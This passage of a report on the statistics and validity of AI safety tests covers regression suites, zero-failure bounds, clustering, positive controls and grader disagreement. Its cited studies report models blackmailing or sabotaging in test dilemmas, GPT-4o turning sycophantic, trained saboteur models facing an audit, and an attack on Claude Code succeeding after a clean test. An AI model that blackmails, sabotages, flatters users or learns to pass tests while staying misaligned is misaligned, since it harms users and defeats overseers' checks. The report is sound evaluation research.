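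A repair to the test software can have the same effect, even when the model has not changed. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos. One video in each pair showed something physically impossible, such as an object passing through a solid barrier, and the model had to pick the possible one. The researchers ran each pair under four configurations, which gave 2,024 verdicts. They then found that their software had been averaging meaningless zeros into the scores. Correcting this changed 41 verdicts, but accuracy rose from 48.3% to just 48.5%. Six pairs got better and five got worse, including three that went from correct in all four configurations to wrong in all four.

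Accuracy can rise even when the number of correct judgments falls. When Huo and colleagues made a second, deliberate change to the scoring method, accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but the number of correctly judged pairs fell from 228 to 226. They had excluded pairs on which the four configurations split two against two, and there were more of these after the change. A developer who reports a pass rate should also report how many items the rate excludes.

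A model's behaviour can change without changing its verdict on a regression test. For example, if a grader passes both refusals and harmless answers, a model can switch from one to the other and still pass. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer models from four families and reports that the updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often. Developers who want to detect such changes need to record refusals separately.

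### How a suite wears out

A regression suite becomes less informative when developers train a model on its items or very similar ones, because the model may learn to pass the tests without learning the broader behaviour they were meant to sample.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the trials. The researchers then generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses brought it to about 1%.

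That result would look like a great success in a regression test, but the training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits covering other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". They saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

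The researchers got better results when they trained the model on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The test score improved by the same amount with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the separate audits. An improved score is therefore better evidence when the training did not resemble the test, and readers can't judge whether it did unless the developer describes the training.

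Items can also leak into training data by accident, for example when a developer publishes them and a later model is trained on web pages that discuss them. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have been trained on discussions of it. Leakage is a particular problem for regression tests because it tends to favour the new version, which may have been trained on items that the old version was not.

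If developers replaced the test items for every release, they would lose the comparison with earlier results. They can instead keep the frozen suite, add a private set of new items for each release, and run both the old and new versions on the new items. If the new version scores higher than the old one on the frozen suite but not on the new items, the developer has reason to suspect that the frozen suite no longer measures improvement reliably.

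### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

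OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update. Results on its standard test sets, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small share of ChatGPT's users, people seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

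Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers had to choose between this impression and the good test results, and they released the update. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

The gap in coverage was the most obvious fault, but the user trial also had a weakness. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. The trial used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. OpenAI was therefore partly testing the model on what it had just been trained to do, so users' approval was weak evidence that the update was good for them.

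OpenAI also reported that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested individually, but that together they may have caused the problem. Regression testing therefore has to include the final, combined version. After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release, even when those concerns come from testers' impressions and the other measurements look good.

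### What a pass supports

If the developer in the invented example had set a margin of one point in advance, it could say with 95% confidence that any loss on a suite of this kind was no larger than one point. It should also publish the ten newly failing items, or at least the hazards they concern.

The developer could not conclude from this result that the new version is safe. The 38 items that both versions fail count as "no change", however serious the failures are. An old version with a poor record is also easy to match or beat. In medicine, a newer model for predicting sepsis outperformed its predecessor but still raised many false alarms.

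A perfect score on both versions doesn't prove that the system is safe either, partly because a limited number of passes can't rule out a low failure rate. The suicide-risk filter scored perfectly before and after its update, yet it still missed people at risk in the field study.

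## How much does a test with no failures prove?

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on how often the system fails on inputs like those in the test. For 500 independent trials, the limit is about 0.6%. The limit is higher if many of the trials are near-copies of one another. A result with no failures is not evidence of safety if the test could not have detected a failure.

### The upper bound

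Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of the inputs a tester draws from. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 trials in a row, but one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 61% chance.

The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

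(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small trials of new medical treatments.

The suicide-risk filter caught all 500 messages in its suite, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 0.6%. If it missed more than 0.6% of messages like these, a test of 500 would reveal at least one miss more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 0.6%, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the filter before the test.

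Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. It appeared in the medical literature by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies still use it for side effects that did not occur in their trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons who report series of operations without a death or complication. It draws on a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

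A low bound can still allow many failures. If people use a chatbot a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.6% means 6,000 failures a day. The filter's bound applies only to messages from people at risk. If 1% of a million daily conversations involve such a person, as in the field study, the filter could miss 60 of those people a day without exceeding the bound. To show that a chatbot fails no more than once per million uses, a developer would need about 3 million trials with no failures.

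Some researchers try to avoid such large tests by measuring more than passes and failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to the worst query expected in a much larger deployment. A query with a one in a thousand chance of producing the behaviour would usually pass an ordinary test, but it can still contribute to this forecast. Since the forecast depends on only ten values, it is sensitive to which queries were in the test.

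At the other extreme, a handful of clean runs proves very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measures how often AI agents do damage while carrying out office tasks. Where an agent did no damage in eight runs of a task, the paper gives an upper limit of 36.9% on its damage rate, using a two-sided 95% interval. The one-sided formula above would give 31%. On another task, the same agent did damage in 4 of 16 runs. An agent that does damage a quarter of the time still has a 10% chance of doing none in eight runs.

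The true failure rate may be far lower than the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead people who use it in further calculations, for example to decide whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks. It recommends combining the clean result with everything else that people know. The starting assumptions matter a lot when a test finds no failures. Two standard ways of representing prior ignorance, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, give average failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1% after 500 clean trials.

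### How far a clean result should change beliefs

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs uses likelihood ratios to calculate which safety claims a clean test can support. A clean result in *n* independent trials is more likely at the lower of two failure rates, by this factor:

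[(1 − lower rate) / (1 − higher rate)]ⁿ

A clean result on the filter's 500 messages is about 12 times as likely if the miss rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the 1% rate a probability of about 7%. Someone who thought the 1% rate was ten times as likely as the 0.5% rate should still give the 1% rate a probability of about 45%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so it hardly helps to distinguish them.

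Kaur calculates how many clean trials are needed for several claims:

| Claim | Failure rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

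False certification means that a system with the stated failure rate passes every trial by luck. The false certification row is the upper bound in another form, since it takes 299 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1%. The choice between the other rows depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers the two rates equally likely beforehand, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator needs a factor of 100.

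Kaur bases a defence of safety benchmarks on the table. Seven of the eight published suites that Kaur examined have at least 299 items, which is enough to provide good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. The largest, with 2,100 items, is too small to do the same for 0.1%. This argument concerns only the number of items. Kaur acknowledges that two of the eight suites don't measure harmful responses: XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam.

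No practical test is large enough to give strong evidence against very rare failures. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a result with no failures shifts the odds by less than a factor of two when the failure rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare. For harms that are this rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

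### The choice of comparison

The factors of 2, 10 and 100 in Kaur's table all compare a failure rate with half that rate. Kaur chose this comparison because safety reports most often claim reductions of about 50%. A different comparison can change the answer considerably:

| A failure rate of 1% compared with | Factor from 500 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
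| 0.9% | 1.7 | 2,281 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 255 |
| Zero | 152 | 230 |

A developer could therefore describe the same 500 passes as strong evidence or as almost none. The factor of 152 means only that a failure rate of zero explains the result much better than a rate of 1% does. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a rate of 0.01% would explain the result nearly as well. Readers need to know both of the rates that a likelihood ratio compares.

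The comparison also affects one of Kaur's more surprising conclusions, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 trials and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, while exactly one failure favours it by a factor of about 7. The single failure still favours the lower rate because a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. Both results are therefore reassuring, so comparing them doesn't show that reassuring results are stronger evidence than worrying ones.

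When the two rates are far lower, a single failure favours the higher rate by a factor of almost two, and a test with no failures provides almost no evidence for either rate. Kaur also distinguishes how often a model fails from whether it can produce a particular harmful output at all. One reproducible example can settle the second question, but a test with no failures is little evidence about what a different method of prompting would produce.

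### What counts as one trial

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent. The filter's 500 messages are 50 scenarios in 10 wordings each, and a filter that recognises one wording of a scenario will probably recognise the others. The suite therefore provides less information than 500 unrelated messages would.

Statisticians often correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

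Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of items in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a cluster are. If ρ is 0, results for different wordings of a scenario are no more alike than results for messages from different scenarios. If ρ is 1, all wordings of a scenario pass or fail together. With 10 wordings and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 messages are then equivalent to about 91 independent ones (500/5.5), which raises the upper bound from 0.6% to 3.2%. If ρ were 1, there would be only 50 independent trials, and the bound would be 5.8%.

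The 3.2% is approximate because the design effect describes how clustering increases the variance of an estimate, which isn't quite the same as its effect on the chance of a clean result. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios. With the same average similarity of 0.5, it gives a bound of about 2.0%. The direction of the correction is certain, but its size depends on how failures cluster.

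The company also can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because without failures it can't tell whether failures come in groups. It needs a value from an earlier test that did have failures. Clustered standard errors, which Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, have a similar problem. They add up how far the results in each cluster differ from the overall average. After a clean run, all these differences are zero, so the standard error is zero, which suggests perfect certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against formulas of this type, which rely on large samples, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

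Researchers have measured substantial clustering in repeated runs of the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models classified each item ten times, and ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the main test set. Ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. No number of repeats can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings, which is two when ρ is 0.5. Neither study measured safety failures, and answers to different wordings may be less alike than answers to one repeated prompt, but a ρ of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

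Larsen found that, for one small model, a single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time. More runs make the verdict on a particular prompt more reliable, but they don't show what would happen with prompts that aren't in the test.

The upper limit on a failure rate depends on the trial unit, which is what the tester counts as one independent test. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation system raised no false signals on 20 physical components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4% from the same data. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components and treats the lower figure as descriptive.

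For a fixed set of unrelated prompts, each prompt naturally counts as one trial. Kaur argues that when an expert tries to break a model by adapting each attempt to the last response, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A second trial would need to start again with another person or random seed and no information shared with the first. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, likewise counts whole episodes as trials and warns that related actions within an episode don't add independent trials.

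### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an early example of why the unit matters. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported that four responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card reports four failed prompts, but not how many responses were harmful. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. Users would care about this rate because it measures the responses they receive. The card adds that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, which suggests that the failures were clustered.

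Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI companies, published between 2023 and May 2025, including technical reports and system cards for GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. The documents gave exact counts of both failures and trials for only one result, and none reported how strongly the results were clustered. All nine predate the current models, so the review can't show how companies report such results today.

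The missing numbers matter because "0%" can be rounded. Two failures in 500 trials is a rate of 0.4%, which a company could round to 0%. Kaur proposes that developers report the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt and an estimate of ρ. Developers normally have the counts already, but estimating ρ may require data from another test.

### Positive controls

A test with no failures may mean that the system has no fault, or that the test couldn't find one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, 500 clean trials put the rate of detected failures below 0.6%, but the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2% if the grader recognises only half of all failures, and the trials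 set no upper limit on it if the grader recognises none.

Testers can check whether a test finds a fault by running it on a positive control, a model known to have that fault. The filter company could run its suite on an old filter known to miss indirect messages. If the old filter also scored 500 out of 500, the new filter's perfect score would be no evidence that it catches such messages.

The test must also give different results for acceptable models than for unsafe ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing campaign gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign, meaning one that gets no harmful output, is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than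 0.1%. If the campaign instead gets harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, even five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one did at the 10% rate. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a test informative. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a positive control for Anthropic's alignment audits, which look for harmful intentions or behaviour before a model's release. The researchers trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They gave Bowman these three and two benign models without telling him which were which. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts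 per model from about 700 starting instructions, and Bowman then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly.

The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of transcripts. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The experiment therefore gives some reason to trust a clean audit by a person and the software together, but much less reason to trust a clean summary from the software alone.

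Three saboteurs are a small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row 5% of the time, so the detection rate remains very uncertain. The researchers also trained the models to commit sabotage but not to hide it. They list harder cases that still need testing: models that underperform subtly, conceal their intentions or recognize the audit.

A model deliberately built with a fault, which researchers call a model organism, may be a poor stand-in for a model whose fault arose naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) requires a model organism to reliably show the intended behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and internal activity. If training left the model incoherent, it would be easy to spot by its incoherence rather than by the intended fault. All four earlier projects reviewed in the paper measured the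 intended behaviour, but most reported little about the other requirements.

*Lessons from building a model organism testbed* raises a more basic problem. Researchers build model organisms because they can't find natural examples of some faults by watching what models do, so they tend to build models whose faults are easier to expose than the ones they worry about. A test should at least catch such a model, and if it doesn't, there is clear reason to distrust its clean results. But catching the model doesn't show that the test would find a better-hidden fault.

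### From test inputs to real use

The filter's test suite gave an upper bound of 0.6% on its miss rate, but in the field study the filter missed 20 of the 100 people at risk. Bad luck can't explain the difference, because a filter with that miss rate would miss fewer than one person in 100 on average. Even the bound of 5.8%, which counts only the 50 scenarios, is far too low. The real conversations were different from the company's test messages, and the formula doesn't account for that difference.

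To apply a test result to real use, a developer needs a linking assumption that connects failures on test inputs to failures on real ones. The usual assumption is that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. Kaur uses a simple example to argue that some such assumption is necessary. Suppose a system fails on every input of one type and on no others, and that this type is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real use. The test will probably show no failures, however many inputs of other types it contains, but the system will fail almost every time in real use.

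If the suite represents only some real cases, the bound is weaker. In the earlier coverage example, the three kinds of message missing from the filter's suite made up 30% of real at-risk cases. Even if the 0.6% bound held for the other 70%, the filter could miss every case in the untested 30% without failing a test. The overall bound would be 0.7 × 0.6% + 30%, or about 30.4%, which is compatible with the 20% miss rate in the field. To support a bound of 1% with these 500 messages, the company would have to show that the suite represented at least 99.6% of real at-risk cases. Adding more wordings of the same scenarios would not help.

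Kaur compared prompts from two well-known benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. Their designers intended them to resemble real attacks, but the comparison doesn't show whether they do, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

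Attackers can also look for inputs that a test left out. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which none of 72 attack scenarios succeeded, though each was run ten times. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios were. An independent researcher then tried a different attack, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Both results can be correct, because neither bound applies to an attack unlike those in the test.

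## Does a safety test measure what its name says?

A safety test often measures something narrower than its name suggests, and sometimes something else. Nobody can observe properties such as "harmfulness" and "bias" directly, so test designers have to choose a definition, a set of prompts and a grader. Tests with the same name often rank AI models quite differently, partly because of these choices.

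The upper bounds in the previous section all depend on a count of failures, so a bound of 0.6% is only as informative as the definition of "failure" the grader applied.

### Constructs

Psychologists had the same difficulty with properties like anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a property a construct, meaning "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Harmfulness is a construct when researchers attribute it to an AI model.

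In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating needs no other evidence. If the tester says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset. The tester then needs more evidence. Scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55), which ambition would not explain. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, whereas scores on a test of ambition probably would correlate with them.

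People can also read a safety score in two ways. If a model refuses 98% of the harmful prompts in a suite, the score is a good prediction of how it will respond to the same prompts tomorrow. Someone who takes the score to mean that the model is harmless has to rule out other explanations for it, such as that the model refuses any prompt containing an alarming word.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same answer when repeated. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat reliability and validity as two regions of one scale. Both require measurements to agree, but reliability is agreement between "maximally similar methods", such as two runs of the same test suite with the same grader, while validity is agreement between very different methods, such as a test suite and clinicians'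 judgements of real conversations.

Noise limits how closely a test can track anything else. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so if two runs of a test correlate at 0.49, its correlation with another measure can be at most 0.7.

A reliable test can still be worthless. For example, a grader that labels every response unsafe is consistent, but its verdicts contain no information about the model. Running each item more times makes the score more repeatable but doesn't correct a bad definition of what the test measures.

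### Kinds of validity evidence

Content evidence shows that the test items are a fair sample of the situations the tester wants to know about. A coverage audit supplies part of this evidence by finding hazards that no test item covers.

Criterion evidence is a correlation between test scores and an outcome that people care about for its own sake. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who might use a block-arranging test because it predicts something useful, even though the employer doesn't care whether workers can arrange blocks. The evidence is predictive if the outcome comes after the test and concurrent if the tester measures both at about the same time. For an AI model, the natural criterion is its behaviour after release.

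The criterion used to validate a test may be no more accurate than the test itself. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists found a theory that explained why, so people no longer check them by touch. Automated graders of AI responses are at the earlier stage, because developers still judge them by how well they agree with human reviewers, who often disagree with one another.

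Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between tests of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske argued that researchers need both and can get them by measuring several traits with several methods. One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's traits through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each child more than any particular trait. Campbell and Fiske call this influence of the method on the scores "method variance".

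They therefore proposed that two tests of the same trait using different methods should agree more than two tests of different traits using the same method. They also observed that psychological tests usually fail this requirement, so failing it would not make an AI benchmark unusual.

Too high a correlation with tests of other things can also count against a test. Three parts of a social intelligence test from the 1930s correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, and with parts of a test of general mental alertness at between 0.29 and 0.48, so the results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

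### Does validity belong to the test or to its interpretation?

Measurement specialists disagree about what "valid" describes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two co-authors, under which a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Under this definition, validity is a property of the test, regardless of how people use the results.

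Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two specialists in educational testing, instead applied the term "validity" to how a test's scores are interpreted and used. Kane's method is to write out every inference between a score and a decision, then look for evidence for each one. For an AI model, the chain might run from the responses in a test to responses to similar prompts, then to behaviour in real use, and finally to a decision to release the model. Evidence for the first inference does not support the others. Messick also included the consequences of testing, according to *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which applies social-science measurement to generative AI. In one of the paper's examples, a company measures demeaning text in order to suppress it, and the system then also blocks replies to people from the demeaned groups who want help writing about their own lives.

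The phrase "a validated benchmark" is incomplete under either view of validity. Borsboom's definition requires the seller to show that harmfulness is a real attribute of models and that it produces the scores. If the seller follows Messick and Kane instead, they have to name the interpretation, the use and the kind of system the validation covers. A benchmark might be valid for choosing which responses a person should read but not for certifying a product.

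When developers say a safety test has been validated, they often mean only that its grader's verdicts matched human labels on a sample. This is useful evidence about the scoring, but Wallach and colleagues call it "a single, very narrow definition of validity".

The two views differ on composite scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not be correlated. It doesn't measure a single attribute in Borsboom's sense, yet doctors can still have good evidence for using it. A safety index that averages refusal, privacy and bias is a similar composite. Kane's view fits safety claims better, because people use them to make decisions. Borsboom's definition is still useful for checking a company's claim that such an index measures one property of its model.

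### From a broad idea to a score

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels: the broad idea, an explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting scores. Suppose researchers want to measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups. They choose the groups and define demeaning text by a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Their instrument is the people who count these patterns, their written instructions, and a rule for adding up the counts.

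Separating the levels makes faults easier to locate. Omitting common slurs from the list is a fault in the definition, whereas a software bug that leaves one pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument. Separating them also lets more people take part, because they can criticize the definition without reading any code. For example, someone with a disability can object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", an objection that Wallach and colleagues encountered in their own work.

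Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* that researchers must define the amount, the instances and the population as well as the concept. Researchers who want to know how common stereotyping is in typical use will greatly overestimate it if they collect examples from people trying to provoke it.

Whether a test result is good evidence depends on the claim as well as the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers who support claims of general reasoning ability with scores on narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on that paper, gives the example that accuracy at arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but very little evidence that it is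 intelligent. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measures.

Few benchmark developers seem to take all these steps. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks, mostly of capabilities. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* reports that nearly all had weaknesses in how they defined the concept, turned it into a test or supported their claims. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

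### Five definitions of harmfulness

"Harmfulness" shows how far definitions can diverge. The broad idea includes helping a criminal, insulting someone and giving dangerous advice. The five benchmarks in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* narrow it in the same way at first, by taking their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI companies. Their graders then apply quite different standards:

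| Benchmark | What its grader treats as unsafe | Average score on its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | 57% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing response that is not a refusal | 0.21 out of 1 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 20% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a policy, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.5 out of 5 |

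The researchers, Khan and Hadfield-Menell, also had each grader score the responses to the other benchmarks' prompts. For the same set of responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the unsafe rate was 97% with the benchmark's own grader, about 45% with StrongREJECT's, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its models gave harmful answers 12% of the time or 97% of the time, depending on the grader it used.

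The graders disagreed most about borderline responses. When a prompt asked how data breaches can expose private information, some graders counted a substantive explanation as unsafe, while others did so only if it gave step-by-step detail. They also disagreed about refusals that also explained the sensitive topic. A grader that follows a broad definition of harm isn't wrong to flag these responses, but a reader who sees only "harmful response rate" can't tell which definition the grader followed.

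### How much the grader changes the result

To compare the influence of graders and prompts, the researchers tested 13 open models on every combination of the five prompt sets and five graders. Four were ordinary chat models, three were "abliterated" models, altered to remove their tendency to refuse, and six were other modified versions, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and every grader scored that same answer, so random variation in the answers could not explain differences between graders.

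A model's unsafe rate varied more when the grader changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed (0.099). The grader had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. The researchers call this comparison suggestive, because the sample is small and the statistical test only just reached the usual threshold. The graders also differed in language model, instructions and scoring scale all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

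Graders with strict, explicit rules gave more consistent results. JailbreakBench's grader, which looks for specific harmful details, varied least across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.139 for HarmEval's broad ethical standard. The graders disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had selected for toxic wording. A strict grader is not necessarily more valid, since it may miss harmful responses that lack detail.

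Graders can also go out of date. ForbiddenQuestions grades responses with ChatGLM2-6B, a small, older language model that labels nearly all responses from current models unsafe and so can hardly distinguish one model from another. The researchers recommend repeatedly checking automated graders against current models' responses, including long explanations and partial refusals.

Earlier studies cited in the same paper also found that an apology at the start of a response could shift graders' preferences by up to 98%, and that some graders overestimated the success of attacks three- or fourfold. These errors can change a model's test score without any change in how dangerous the model is.

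### Do tests of the same harm agree?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's requirement to ten categories of harm. For each category, they calculated how strongly different benchmarks' rankings of the 13 models correlated. They compared this with how strongly a single benchmark's ranking in that category correlated with its rankings in other categories. A category passes if the first correlation is higher.

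| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
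| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories pass, but three of those passes have margins below 0.01, and three of the failures have margins below 0.03. Thirteen models are far too few to settle such small differences, since a correlation of 0.84 from a sample that size has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.95. The much wider gaps for hate, political campaigning and privacy matter more. In these categories, a model's rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on the harm being tested.

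The high figures in the last column may also have an innocent explanation. A model that tends to refuse will probably refuse requests of every kind, so its ranks for fraud and malware should be similar.

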